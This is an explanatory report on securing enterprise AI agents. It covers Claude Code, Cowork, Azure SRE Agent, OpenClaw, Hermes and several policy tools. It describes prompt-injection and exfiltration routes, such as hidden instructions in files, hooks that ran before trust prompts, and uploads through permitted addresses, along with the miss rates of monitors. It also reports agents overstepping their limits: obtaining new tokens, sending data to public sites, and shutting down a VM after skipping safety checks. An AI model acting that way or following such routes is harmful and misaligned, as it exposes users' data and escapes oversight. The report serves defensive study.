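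Reviewing a connector's code doesn't make the data it returns safe. A GitHub connector free of malware can still deliver a project description in which a stranger has hidden instructions for the agent. Anthropic therefore uses a small, fast model to inspect what tools return before the agent reads it, although this adds delay and misses some attacks. Checking the logs afterwards would help little, because an attack would appear there only as an authorised request that succeeded. The company can also reduce the damage by giving the connector fewer rights, such as permission to read a database but not change it.

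### Settings that loaded before the user agreed

A software project can include settings for Claude Code so that everyone on a team works the same way. These settings can contain hooks, which run commands automatically. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a new folder, but it used to process some of the folder's settings before they answered. Opening a stranger's project just to review it could run the stranger's commands. Anthropic received three reports of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026.

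*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws found by Check Point, which may not be exactly the three that Anthropic counts. Anthropic's example is a hook that ran before the trust question appeared. But in Check Point's test, the hook ran after the user had agreed, and the problem was that the question included no warning about it. The other two flaws took effect before the user could answer. One started a program of the attacker's choice, and the other sent the attacker the user's key for Anthropic's models.

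Anthropic fixed the three flaws 19 to 61 days after Check Point reported them. It made the warning clearer and stopped Claude Code from starting MCP servers or contacting any server until the user agrees. It advises other developers to treat a project's settings like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's disk. The user still makes the decision and may click through this prompt as readily as any other.

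### A harmful request from a trusted user

In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested the company's staff by sending an employee what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The employee ran it. Most of the prompt was routine, but one step was for Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

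Most defences against prompt injection look for actions the user didn't ask for. In this case the user had asked for the action, so there was nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. It concludes that the only reliable protection is to keep the credential files out of the agent's reach and block the outgoing connection no matter who requests it.

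By default, Claude Code's sandbox doesn't fully do this. It lets commands read credential files, and in manual mode it prompts the user to approve each new network address. An employee who already believes the request is genuine would probably approve it. To stop this attack, a company has to block access to the credential files and set the list of permitted addresses centrally, so that employees can't add to it.

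After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added a marker to the conversation so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Data leaving through an approved address

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on its list of permitted addresses. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could exploit this by getting a file with hidden instructions into the user's folder, along with a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The VM worked as Anthropic had designed it, but the files still got out because they were sent to an address the network filter allowed.

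Anthropic now treats each entry on the list as permitting everything that anyone can do at that address, though it had previously thought of the list as a set of safe destinations. If a company permits a file-sharing site so that Dana can download a form, it also permits her agent to upload files to any account on the site, including an attacker's. Claude Code's documentation gives a similar warning about GitHub, where anyone can open an account.

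A company can narrow such a rule by limiting the action as well as the address, as OpenShell's read-only rule for the weather service does. Cowork couldn't use a read-only rule because it has to send data to the model, so Anthropic instead limited which account the agent can use. A new filter inside the VM accepts requests to Anthropic only if they carry the token issued to that VM, so the attacker's key no longer works. The filter has to be in the VM because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

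In this case, as in the others, Anthropic reports no failure of the long-established components, gVisor and the hypervisors, but its own network filter and handling of project settings both had flaws. It advises other developers to be wary of security components they have built themselves. That is sensible, but every agent product needs some custom code to connect the standard parts, and a buyer should ask who has tested it.

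### What company security software can't see

Large companies usually install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It monitors which programs run and what they open, and can stop them if they behave suspiciously. When security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why their EDR couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. The agent runs inside a virtual machine (VM), which appears from outside as a single process. The isolation that contains the agent also prevents the EDR from monitoring activity inside the VM.

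Claude Code's process sandbox is a weaker boundary, but its commands run as ordinary programs on the computer, so EDR can observe them. A company that requires full monitoring may therefore find the stronger isolation harder to approve.

Anthropic's first remedy was to let administrators export records of Cowork's activity, though it conceded that retrieving logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. In June, Cowork's activity was also missing from Anthropic's audit logs and from its Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of employees' Claude use. Pluto Security, which examined the product, called the audit gap "the single most consequential limitation for enterprise deployments".

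Anthropic has since closed part of the gap. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) reports that Enterprise customers have been able to retrieve full Cowork transcripts through the Compliance API since 26 August, though the audit log still excludes Cowork. Companies can also stream events, including tool calls, file access and approvals, to their own monitoring systems. According to Anthropic, an administrator must set this up before any events are sent.

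These records can show what the agent was asked to do and which tools it used. But they come from the vendor's own software, so they don't give the company the independent view that EDR provides on the rest of the computer.

### Cowork's move to the cloud

Anthropic began running Cowork sessions on its own servers in July, after the May account, and its *Claude Cowork architecture overview* now describes this as the default. Both the agent loop and the code run in a temporary sandbox there, much as code does in claude.ai. Existing desktop installations can still use the local VM. Anthropic says cloud sessions stay off for companies on the Enterprise plan until the organisation's owner enables them.

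The cloud design puts the loop back inside an isolated environment, which restores some of what Cowork lost when the loop left the VM. All traffic from the sandbox passes through a filter outside it that the agent can't change. The sandbox holds only tokens that expire within hours, and credentials for connected services, such as a mailbox, never enter it. The sandbox also can't reach the company's internal network.

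In return, the company has to let its data leave its own machines. If Dana's agent needs a file from her laptop, the Claude desktop app fetches it from a folder she has connected, and Anthropic's servers process it. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* adds that local MCP servers still run on the user's computer and work only while the app is open. EDR can't observe the cloud sessions either, because they run entirely outside the company's machines.

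The network rules also don't apply to Claude's web search and web fetch tools or to MCP servers, which have separate controls. Anthropic warns that if the user lets Claude operate the computer's screen directly, no sandbox separates Claude from whatever is open there.

### Automatic approval and other model-level defences

Anthropic also tries to make harmful actions less likely by training its models to resist prompt injection and adding filters that look for injected instructions. The May account reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, then a recent model, succeeded about 0.1% of the time in a standard test. When attackers could adapt and try 100 times, they succeeded in 5 to 6% of cases.

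Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second model decides whether Claude's actions may go ahead. Claude can read files and edit the current project without a check. For most other actions, the second model reads the user's messages and Claude's proposed action. It doesn't see Claude's explanations or the results of earlier tools, so it isn't directly exposed to Claude's arguments or to instructions injected into a web page. A quick check stops any action that looks doubtful, and a slower one then reviews the stopped actions.

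| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data theft missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, Claude tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting shared files to tidy up. Anthropic's claim that auto mode catches 83% of these actions comes from the 17% miss rate in the table. The slower check makes the system much less annoying but lets through more of the actions the system is meant to stop.

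The 83% figure comes from only 52 real actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that somebody refused or noticed later, so it may leave out the hardest ones to spot. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to.

Later results are better. In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, attacked the system with simulated cases, and the system's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three newer Claude models in auto mode. But Trajectory had developed those attacks against an older model, and the automated attacker in Anthropic's tests of Claude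 Fable 5.1 was much more successful.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for not relying on these defences alone. One is that any defence based on probability will sometimes fail, and an agent that works for hours gives it many chances to fail. The other, which came from the staff exercise, is that a model that checks actions against the user's wishes can't help when the user has been tricked. Anthropic has since added a rule against sending secrets outside, which the second model should apply even if the user asks to send them, but the model still has to recognise when the rule applies. In its documentation, Anthropic describes auto mode as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary.

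Even so, auto mode is probably safer than what many developers were doing before. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and smaller teams. It left the choice to Enterprise administrators at first, and said in October that it would email them before changing their default.

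Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes Claude makes to production systems, even though the company's own study found that people caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven. Users do seem to pay attention to some requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands. Some of those rejections are surely about quality rather than danger, but the difference still suggests that a company will get more from human review if it asks for it rarely, and about decisions the reviewer can understand.

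## Azure SRE Agent: limiting what an agent may do with real systems

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and fixes failures in a company's cloud services. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) A sandbox works best when an agent can do its whole job inside it, but this agent has to repair systems outside. It needs permission to restart a failing service, for example, and it still has that permission if it makes a mistake or obeys an injected instruction.

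*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, describes what they learned from running the agent for a year. Like Anthropic's account of its products, this is a seller's description of its own work. The engineers discuss failures frankly but give no figures for how often the agent goes wrong or how much useful work the controls block.

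### Constant approval or permanent credentials

Mehta and Agarwal would reserve human approval for serious changes that nobody can undo. Requiring approval for every change is the simplest safeguard, but they think it defeats the purpose of the agent, because a person is still operating the system one click at a time. It also invites the approval fatigue that Anthropic observed.

The alternative is to give the agent permanent credentials and let it work alone. *AWS Dogwood* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that this is risky because a long-lived key identifies its holder and carries permissions, so anyone who copies it has those permissions until somebody cancels it. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software for securing such keys, but the point is supported by LiteLLM's October attack, where one stored token gave the attacker control of every repository. Even if nobody steals the key,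 it does not stop the agent from using its permissions foolishly.

Microsoft's answer is to leave the agent free inside its own environment and put the limits outside, where the agent can't inspect or change them. Four failures led to this design, and none of them involved an attacker:

| What the agent did | What made it possible | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|---|
| When its GitHub token expired, it worked out the login procedure from its own source code, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens | The agent's commands could read the framework's code | Run commands on a separate machine and keep tokens off it |
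| It had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free public website that extracts text | The network was open | Block outgoing connections by default |
| It found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it | Tool results reached the model unfiltered | Remove secrets from the results first |
| It shut down a virtual machine after three of five safety checks, because the logging service had failed and a past case looked similar | It had a valid permission, and the approval rules didn't cover the route it took | Judge each action by its target and the evidence for it |

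### Microsoft's runtime controls

In the original design, the agent loop, the credentials and the commands the model wrote were all on one machine. Microsoft has since separated them. The loop stays in a trusted part of the system, while each agent's commands run in its own microVM. There the agent can freely install packages and start programs, but it can't reach the software that controls it. Microsoft chose microVMs over containers because each microVM has its own kernel.

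Commands in the microVM still have to log in to Azure, GitHub and other services. As in NanoClaw and NemoClaw, they receive a placeholder, and a proxy outside the microVM swaps in the real credential. Microsoft calls its placeholder a handle, and each handle works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. For example, a handle for pushing code to one branch of a repository won't work on another repository or let the agent change the first repository's settings.

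A stolen handle is therefore almost useless to an attacker. But the real credentials still exist, so an attacker would now target the proxy and whatever supplies them to it. Handles also don't protect passwords that a command returns as ordinary data, like the one in the customer's code. Microsoft is testing a filter for those internally, but it can remove only the secrets it recognises.

None of this stops the agent from using a valid permission badly. For now, Mehta and Agarwal write, the agent can read without asking, a person has to approve every change, and the agent can't delete anything. This is close to the arrangement they criticise, so their argument is more about where they want to take the product than how it works today. They are building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. The guard could let the agent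 restart a disposable test machine that has clearly stopped responding, but would make it wait for a person's approval before shutting down a critical machine or acting after a failed check.

Mehta and Agarwal call this the least settled part of their design and compare it to Claude Code's auto mode, which missed some harmful actions in tests. They recommend fixed rules over a model's judgement wherever possible, but fixed rules alone seem unable to decide whether evidence is convincing.

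Another control depends on who is asking. When a team shares one agent, a junior employee could get it to do something that only an administrator may do. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, because a program with more authority than the person asking is misled into using it for them. Microsoft gives each person one of four roles:

- Readers can watch the agent's work but not direct it.
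- Users can chat with the agent but not change how it behaves for others.
- Operators can manage shared settings but not approve the most powerful actions.
- Administrators can approve those actions or delegate the authority to do so.

A user's role determines which tools, memories and credentials are available in their session. All four agents in the Berlin test let one user read another's data, so this separation would be an advantage, but Microsoft reports no tests of it.

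### Restarting a failing service

Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, part of the product's documentation, gives an example. At 3:47 a.m. PagerDuty, a service that alerts engineers to failures, reports that a web application called `prod-api` is using too much memory. The agent finds that memory use has been rising since 1:30 and is now at 94%. Nobody has deployed new code recently, and the agent has a record of a similar incident in January that a restart resolved. It proposes a restart, an engineer approves, and memory use falls to 42%.

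The permissions for each step are roughly these:

| Step | Permission needed | Who grants it | When it ends | Does a person have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the alert | Access to PagerDuty | Whoever connects PagerDuty to the agent | When somebody disconnects it | No |
| Find the cause | Read access to measurements and deployment history | An administrator, during setup | When somebody removes the role | No |
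| Propose a restart | Nothing new | – | – | No |
| Restart the application | A role that allows changes to it, and approval for this restart | An administrator assigns the role in advance, and an engineer approves the restart | The approval covers one action, but the role stays until somebody removes it | Yes |
| Check the result | Read access, as before | As before | As before | No |

The credential for the restart is short-lived, but the agent keeps the role behind it, so it can propose another restart next week, or any other change the role allows, without a new grant. This makes the choice of role important. An administrator can limit the role to one application and even to particular actions. The broader Contributor role would let the agent manage everything in a group of resources, and Microsoft recommends access to a whole subscription (a company's Azure account or a large part of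 one) only for development and testing.

A company can also give the agent read access only. When the agent then tries the restart, Azure denies the request, and the agent asks for temporary permission to retry the command with a person's credentials. Only someone with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve this, and the retry still fails if that person isn't allowed to restart the application. This is better for least privilege because the agent has no standing permission to make changes. But an administrator's credentials may carry far more rights than a restart requires. The example scope in Microsoft's documentation is the address of Azure's general management service, not of a single application.

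Some limits apply whatever role the agent has. It can't run delete commands or any command for Key Vault, Azure's store of secrets, and it can't modify resources that an administrator has locked as read-only. However, these limits don't block the command that assigns roles, so a company should make sure that the agent's own role doesn't allow it. Otherwise, a single approved command could widen the agent's access.

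In the example's Review mode, the engineer has to wake up to approve the restart, although Microsoft writes that the agent handles all this while the engineer sleeps. The documentation also describes an Autonomous mode, in which the agent makes changes without asking. That is hard to reconcile with Mehta and Agarwal's statement that a person approves every change.

The engineer has to decide quickly, using evidence the agent selected. Part of that evidence is that a restart worked before, but a resemblance to a past case also led the agent to shut down a virtual machine without finishing its safety checks. The check after the restart is weak too, because a restart frees memory whatever the cause of the problem. If the application slowly leaks memory, the alert will come back. The agent records each change, the reason for it and the result, so an engineer could later notice the same restart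 happening every week.

The approval settings are separate from the cloud's own permissions, and an action has to satisfy both. For example, Microsoft notes that switching the agent's Google Cloud connection from read to write gives the agent no new rights in Google Cloud, where someone has to grant them separately.

### Why least privilege is harder for an agent

An ordinary script that restarts `prod-api` whenever memory passes 90% always sends the same command, so an administrator can read it and grant exactly that permission. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure SRE Agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and a larger machine in another. It needs permission for both actions, or it has to stop and ask.

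*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem precisely. For a request *q*, let *T*(*q*) be the smallest set of actions that fulfils it. An agent exceeds its proper privileges if it takes any action outside *T*(*q*). However, usually nobody knows *T*(*q*) in advance. If an engineer asks why customers' payments are slow, the answer might be in the logs of one service or ten, and the agent can only find out by looking.

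Software could try to predict the permissions from the request and revise them as the task changes, but outside text the agent has read could influence the revision. Christodorescu and colleagues note that clearing the agent's context before each revision would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. They recommend policy languages that let software work out how a new rule changes the agent's overall access.

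Permissions that are harmless separately can also do harm together. Suppose the agent can read a service's private logs and post to a public page where customers follow known faults. Both permissions are useful, but together they let the agent publish customers' data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two phone apps, one with access to email credentials and one with access to the internet, that together can leak the credentials.

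Reviewing permissions one at a time misses these combinations. An agent with *n* permissions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 permissions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most are harmless, but a reviewer can't know which without considering what information could pass between the permissions.

### Rules that use context

Researchers have proposed several ways to make rules depend on more than a tool's name. Attribute-based access control bases each decision on facts about the request, such as who is asking, what the tool does and where the data would go. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents. A small client sends each proposed tool call to a central server, which allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. The rules can cover single calls or sequences of calls, and the server can also consult a language model.

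The central server suits a large company because one team can set rules for agents on many machines. Adding the client takes about ten lines of code, but those lines go into the agent's own software, so a malicious plugin there might be able to bypass them. The paper describes the design but reports no test results.

Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which individual users and programs cannot override centrally set rules. An administrator labels each tool, database and agent, for example as sensitive or untrusted. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of where information came from and where it went. A rule can then forbid a path through the graph, such as one from private logs to a public website, even if each step would be acceptable alone.

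No attack succeeded against SEAgent in tests using InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two standard sets of prompt injection attacks, or in tests of other attacks, such as planting false information in a database the agent consults. SEAgent completed about as many ordinary tasks as an agent with no protection. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates each tool, completed up to 34% fewer and blocked up to 20% of harmless actions in tasks that needed several tools.

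These are good results, but they depend on two assumptions that real companies can't make. The first is that all tools come from a trusted supplier, so the results don't cover attacks like the one on MemTensor's plugin. The second is that agents exceed their privileges only when an attacker prompts them to, but all four of Microsoft's failures happened without an attacker. SEAgent's rules would still apply to mistakes, since they depend on where information goes, not why. But they work only if somebody has labelled the tools correctly, and an agent that writes its own code can create routes that nobody has labelled.

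A simpler approach is to check policy on the user's own computer. AgentWall, which works with OpenClaw, Claude Code and several other agents, compares each tool call with a written policy and allows it, denies it or asks the user. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) reports 14 tests, 13 of which gave the expected result. For example, the tool blocked attempts to read saved login keys, and it refused the last five of 35 calls that a script made within a minute, because the limit was 30. Decisions took 0.198 milliseconds on average, too little for users to notice.

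The tests show that the rules engine mostly works, but they show little about whether it would contain an agent, because a script sent the calls directly and no model was trying to complete a task or find a way around a refusal. AgentWall can also check only the calls that pass through it. Its policy is stored in a file in the user's home folder, and changes to it take effect immediately, so the user has to make sure the agent can't edit that file. Aravind presents AgentWall as an addition to containers and virtual machines, not a replacement for them.

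### Strands Box: rules that remember

Strands Box, an open-source tool AWS released in October 2026, combines an operating-system sandbox with contextual rules. The sandbox leaves the agent only four ways to act: shell commands, Python code, MCP tools and network requests (Zorz, 2026). Each has a checkpoint that blocks anything the policy doesn't permit. All four write to the same history, so a rule can depend on what the agent did earlier through a different tool.

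This lets a company restrict combinations of permissions. It can let an agent read customer data and use the internet, but block outgoing requests once the agent has read the data. The block applies whether the agent read the data with a shell command or a Python script. The drawback is that the agent can't look up an error message online after opening a customer's file. It would have to do the research first or pass the question to another agent.

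Other rules can require one action before another, or limit an action's frequency. AWS's examples include:

- letting an agent publish code only after it has run the tests successfully
- capping payments at $100 a day
- allowing three Slack messages in ten minutes, after which the agent receives an error naming the rule, so that it knows to wait

A rule like the first could have stopped Azure SRE Agent from shutting down the virtual machine, by requiring all five safety checks to pass beforehand. NemoClaw's policy, in contrast, checks each request separately, though Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, expects a planned change of policy language to lead to rules about time.

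If a company gives an agent in Strands Box direct access to a file, the operating system controls that access and the history doesn't record it. A rule about customer data therefore fails if the data is in such a file. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that the checkpoints contain complex code, and that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the policy. NanoClaw's developers face the same trade-off. Strands Box is a developer preview that runs only on recent Macs, so companies can't yet use it on Linux servers.

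### When the policy is wrong

A well-built checkpoint can still allow too much if its rules are too permissive, as with the Contributor role in the restart example. Rules can also leave gaps. Microsoft found that its agent could perform a blocked action by using another tool that bypassed the check. It also found that an MCP server could quietly expand what it offered after the company had approved it. Microsoft says it has closed these gaps, but it still discovers others.

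Rules that are too strict cause a different problem. The one unexpected result in AgentWall's tests came from a rule against erasing the whole disk. It matched the start of the command, so it also blocked a command to delete a temporary folder, when AgentWall should have asked the user. Blocking was the safer mistake, but Aravind warns that people eventually bypass a system that interrupts them over trivial things. A company could then be less protected than it would have been under a looser policy.

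AWS's newest product, Greenlight, is meant to catch both kinds of error before a policy takes effect. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on 2 December that the product was available in preview. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Separate software then uses formal logic to find conflicting rules and ways the agent could reach resources it shouldn't. Before accepting a change, the company can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. A record of an agent deleting a temporary folder, for example, would have made the fault in AgentWall's rule obvious.

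Formal logic can prove that a set of rules has a property, but not that the company chose the right property. Past calls are an imperfect guide because they leave out work the agent hasn't done yet and may include things it should never have done. Delta Air Lines and others plan to use Greenlight, so there are no results from companies yet.

A policy can also fail without anyone noticing. GitHub lets companies control Copilot, its coding assistant, through a central settings file that can specify which plugins developers may install and whether they may skip approval prompts (GitHub, 2026). The central settings override each user's own, and Copilot fetches them at every sign-in and refreshes them hourly, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026).

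On 25 September GitHub added a tool that checks this file for errors. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, an article by the consultancy Convective, quotes GitHub's explanation that badly formatted files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". Every setting is optional, so a misspelt setting could easily look like one the company had chosen to leave out. Developers would see no error, and the security team would believe a restriction was in force when it wasn't.

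The checking tool can find a misspelt setting, but not a correctly spelt one that permits the wrong plugin. Convective recommends also testing the policy through the agent itself. After each change, the company should start a new session, confirm which rules it loaded, and have the agent try to open a forbidden folder, contact a blocked address and use a credential it shouldn't have. A script can repeat these tests after every update.

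The company should also check what an agent does when the computer can't apply a rule. Some agents then run without a sandbox, whereas Copilot's local sandbox stops with an error. That sandbox doesn't cover Copilot's cloud sessions or remote machines, so a test that passes on a developer's laptop doesn't show that the agent is confined elsewhere.

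## Open agent stacks compared on enterprise security criteria

A central policy works only if the agent has limits that the policy can control, so a company needs to compare agents' limits before choosing one. OpenClaw's developers have published a checklist for this comparison, listing seven properties an agent should demonstrate before a large company relies on it.

| Property | What it requires | How OpenClaw answers it |
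|---|---|---|
| Separated trust boundary | Commands run somewhere without the gateway's permanent credentials | A sandbox or a temporary cloud machine, if the company sets one up |
| Policy in code | Ordinary software blocks forbidden actions, whether or not the model cooperates | A command meant for a sandbox fails if there is no sandbox, instead of running on the host |
| Authenticated access with bounded roles | The agent knows who is asking, and each person has limited rights | Strangers need approval, and administrators can define roles |
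| Managed secrets | A broken credential disables only the features that depend on it | The rest of the gateway keeps running, but a broken login setup stops it from starting |
| Guarded upgrades | An update can't silently damage saved data | An older version refuses to open a newer version's database |
| Recorded provenance | The system records what it did and where its memories came from | An administrator can delete memories traced to a particular source |
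| Independent stewardship | An accountable body signs releases and publishes flaws, with no separate paid edition | A non-profit foundation does this |

Of OpenClaw's options, the temporary cloud machine addresses the first property most thoroughly. According to OpenClaw, each task gets new credentials that expire after ten minutes. The gateway forwards the machine's requests to the AI model, so the machine never holds the model's key. An attacker who took over the machine could misuse its access for a few minutes but would find no permanent keys to steal.

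The list comes from OpenClaw's developers, who use it mainly to compare their product with a rival, Hermes Agent, and it suits OpenClaw well. They admit that OpenClaw lacks the first property by default because its sandbox is off. They have also toned down some of their claims. In an earlier version, which had six properties, they promised that credentials would not move with the agent's commands, but they now promise this only for permanent credentials.

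Independent stewardship is the property most open to dispute, because the foundation's donors and partners include Microsoft and OpenAI, which both sell their own agents.

### Three criteria the list underweights

The first is a dependency inventory. The list covers who signed a release but doesn't require a record of its contents, and LiteLLM's October release contained malware despite its genuine signature. OpenClaw fixes the exact version of every package in a release, including transitive dependencies, but acknowledges that this "does not make a dependency safe by itself". A company still needs its own searchable inventory that also covers add-ons.

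The second is separation between tenants, meaning users or organisations that shouldn't see each other's data. The list's third property is that developers state which of their boundaries provide security and which are only a convenience. OpenClaw's roles don't protect users from one another, and its developers can satisfy this property by saying so. A buyer who sees "bounded roles" on a checklist could easily expect the roles to provide that protection.

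The third criterion is visibility to company monitoring. According to OpenClaw's *Audit history*, the built-in log records which agent ran, which tools it used and how each action ended, but not prompts, file names, web addresses or results. Leaving these out avoids a second copy of sensitive data, but if an agent uploaded a customer list, the log couldn't show which file had left or where it had gone. OpenClaw also warns that a missing entry doesn't prove that no action took place.

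OpenClaw's log keeps records for 30 days and stores at most 100,000 of them. If 500 people shared a gateway and each caused 20 tool calls a day, the log would be full in ten days. A company would need to export the records and keep separate network logs that the agent can't change.

Official advice supports two of these additions, monitoring and user separation. David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends watching for failed tool calls, which requires good monitoring. David C also warns that an attacker may gain direct use of an agent's tools. This is a strong reason to separate users, because a shared agent's tools could include every user's mailbox. The argument for an inventory is based on the year's package attacks.

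### Hermes Agent and the operating system as the only boundary

Hermes Agent is an open-source personal agent from Nous Research, a venture-funded AI company. It runs on a computer or server and answers through chat apps. It remembers earlier conversations and, according to Nous Research, writes itself a new skill when it solves a hard problem.

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* centers on the claim that only the operating system provides a security boundary against a hostile model. The policy is undated, but OpenClaw's developers quoted this claim in August 2026. Nous Research reasons that any filter inside the agent examines text an attacker may have influenced. A command can also be written in endless ways, so no list of forbidden commands can be complete. The disguised commands that got past OpenClaw's rules support this.

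Hermes still has such filters, but Nous Research treats them as protection against mistakes. Anyone who finds a way past one can report it as an ordinary bug, but Nous Research won't publish a security advisory for it. This probably helps explain why Hermes had no advisories in its repository in August while OpenClaw had 647. OpenClaw's total includes dozens of flaws in its command rules, many of which Nous Research would probably not have counted.

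Users can run Hermes in three ways:

- **On the host, which is the default.** Commands run directly on the computer with the user's rights.
- **With a separate place for commands.** Shell commands and file tools run in a container, on another machine or in a cloud sandbox. Plugins, skills and MCP servers stay outside.
- **With the whole agent wrapped.** Everything runs inside Hermes's own container image or NVIDIA's OpenShell.

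According to the policy, programs that the agent writes for itself also run outside the separate command environment. OpenClaw's developers reviewed Hermes's source code in August and found that these programs could run inside that environment, so the policy may be out of date on this point.

By default, Hermes compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns. Nous Research's *Security* explains that a second model then assesses any command that matches, approving low-risk commands, refusing dangerous ones and referring the rest to the user. Hermes refuses a few catastrophic commands, such as erasing the whole disk, even if the user has turned approvals off. The file tools can't write to folders that hold login keys, but a shell command can, because it runs with the user's full rights.

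Nous Research is inconsistent about how safe this default is. *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* describes Hermes as "secure-by-default", but the security policy supports the default only when the agent reads nothing from outside the operator's control. An engineer who lets Hermes read web pages or incoming email is supposed to wrap the whole agent in a sandbox. The policy is the better guide for a company, because almost any useful office agent reads text from outside.

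When Hermes runs commands in a container, it skips its checks for dangerous commands because those commands can't harm the host. One of the skipped checks looks for commands that upload passwords or key files, which would still be harmful in a container with internet access. Hermes still applies any rules the user has written to forbid particular commands.

A network proxy can fill much of this gap, though it is off by default and works only with Docker. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes how the proxy gives the container placeholders instead of real model keys and blocks connections to addresses outside a permitted list, which initially contains ten model providers. If the user has put cloud credentials in the container, those for Amazon and some for Google stay readable there, and some programs can bypass the proxy by opening their own connections.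 Nous Research's documents are inconsistent about whether model keys normally reach a container without the proxy, so a company should check its own installation.

Hermes assumes a single operator. All approved users have the same level of trust, and the policy tells operators to run separate copies if they want to give people different rights. *Security* lists isolation between sessions as a protection. But by default, commands run with the operator's full rights, so one approved user could probably still get the agent to read the file that stores another's conversation.

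### Whether wrapping the whole agent is enough

Nous Research has a good argument for wrapping. A boundary around the whole agent covers every plugin, skill and MCP server, including code that nobody reviewed. A wrapper would have kept MemTensor's malicious plugin away from the rest of the computer, which OpenClaw's own sandbox could not do. A company that wraps the agent also doesn't have to trust Hermes's developers to have written perfect filters.

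Hermes also suits a single careful engineer. It refuses a command that needs approval if nobody responds within five minutes, and it ignores requests from strangers on chat apps. It sends no usage data to Nous Research. An engineer can turn on snapshots and use them to undo damage to a project.

OpenClaw's developers argue that running an entire agent in a virtual machine protects the host but doesn't separate the agent's parts. The chat connections, credentials and command line may all be accessible from one user account inside the virtual machine. An injected command could then read the credentials without escaping the virtual machine. NemoClaw has a version of this problem because it runs OpenClaw's gateway and the agent under the same account.

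The reply is correct, but it applies to wrapping on its own. The two methods protect against different attacks, and a company can combine them:

| Attack | Sandbox for commands only | Wrapper only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injected command reads the gateway's saved credentials | Stopped | Succeeds, unless the wrapper keeps them outside | Stopped |
| A malicious plugin reads other files on the computer | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
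| A malicious plugin reads the user's prompts | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

These results assume that the company hasn't mounted the files or credentials inside the sandbox. Only network limits could help in the last row, by stopping the plugin from sending the prompts anywhere.

For maximum security, Nous Research recommends running the Hermes gateway in its own VM or on its own machine and sending the agent's commands to another machine. OpenClaw can do much the same, but only after someone turns on its sandbox. By default, both products run the agent's commands on the same computer that holds the gateway's credentials.

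### The five stacks in December 2026

In the table below, "tested" means the Berlin researchers tried the relevant attack, "documented" means the entry comes from developers' descriptions, and "unknown" means there is no evidence either way. Part of the Hermes column comes from OpenClaw's developers, who read Hermes's source code but didn't attack it.

| | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent | NanoClaw | NemoClaw | IronClaw |
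|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of evidence | May (test), August (documents) | August, plus undated documents | November | May (test), October–November (documents) | May (test of version 0.24.0), July–August (documents) |
| Default isolation | None (tested) | None (documented) | A container for each session (documented) | A container around the whole agent, which stopped four of five attacks (tested) | A sandbox for some tools; four of five attacks failed (tested) |
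| Separation between users | None within a gateway (tested) | None among approved users (documented) | Separate agent groups (documented) | None within a sandbox (tested) | Failed in 0.24.0 (tested); private workspaces since 1.0 (documented) |
| Network limits | Open by default (tested); none for sandboxed commands (documented) | Open by default; optional proxy with Docker (documented) | Open by default; optional lockdown (documented) | Only listed addresses (tested) | Agent could open any web address in 0.24.0 (tested) |
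| Credential handling | Readable by default (tested); optional placeholders (documented) | Files readable by default; optional placeholders with Docker (documented) | Placeholders by default (documented) | Saved credentials out of reach (tested) | Saved credentials out of reach in 0.24.0 (tested) |
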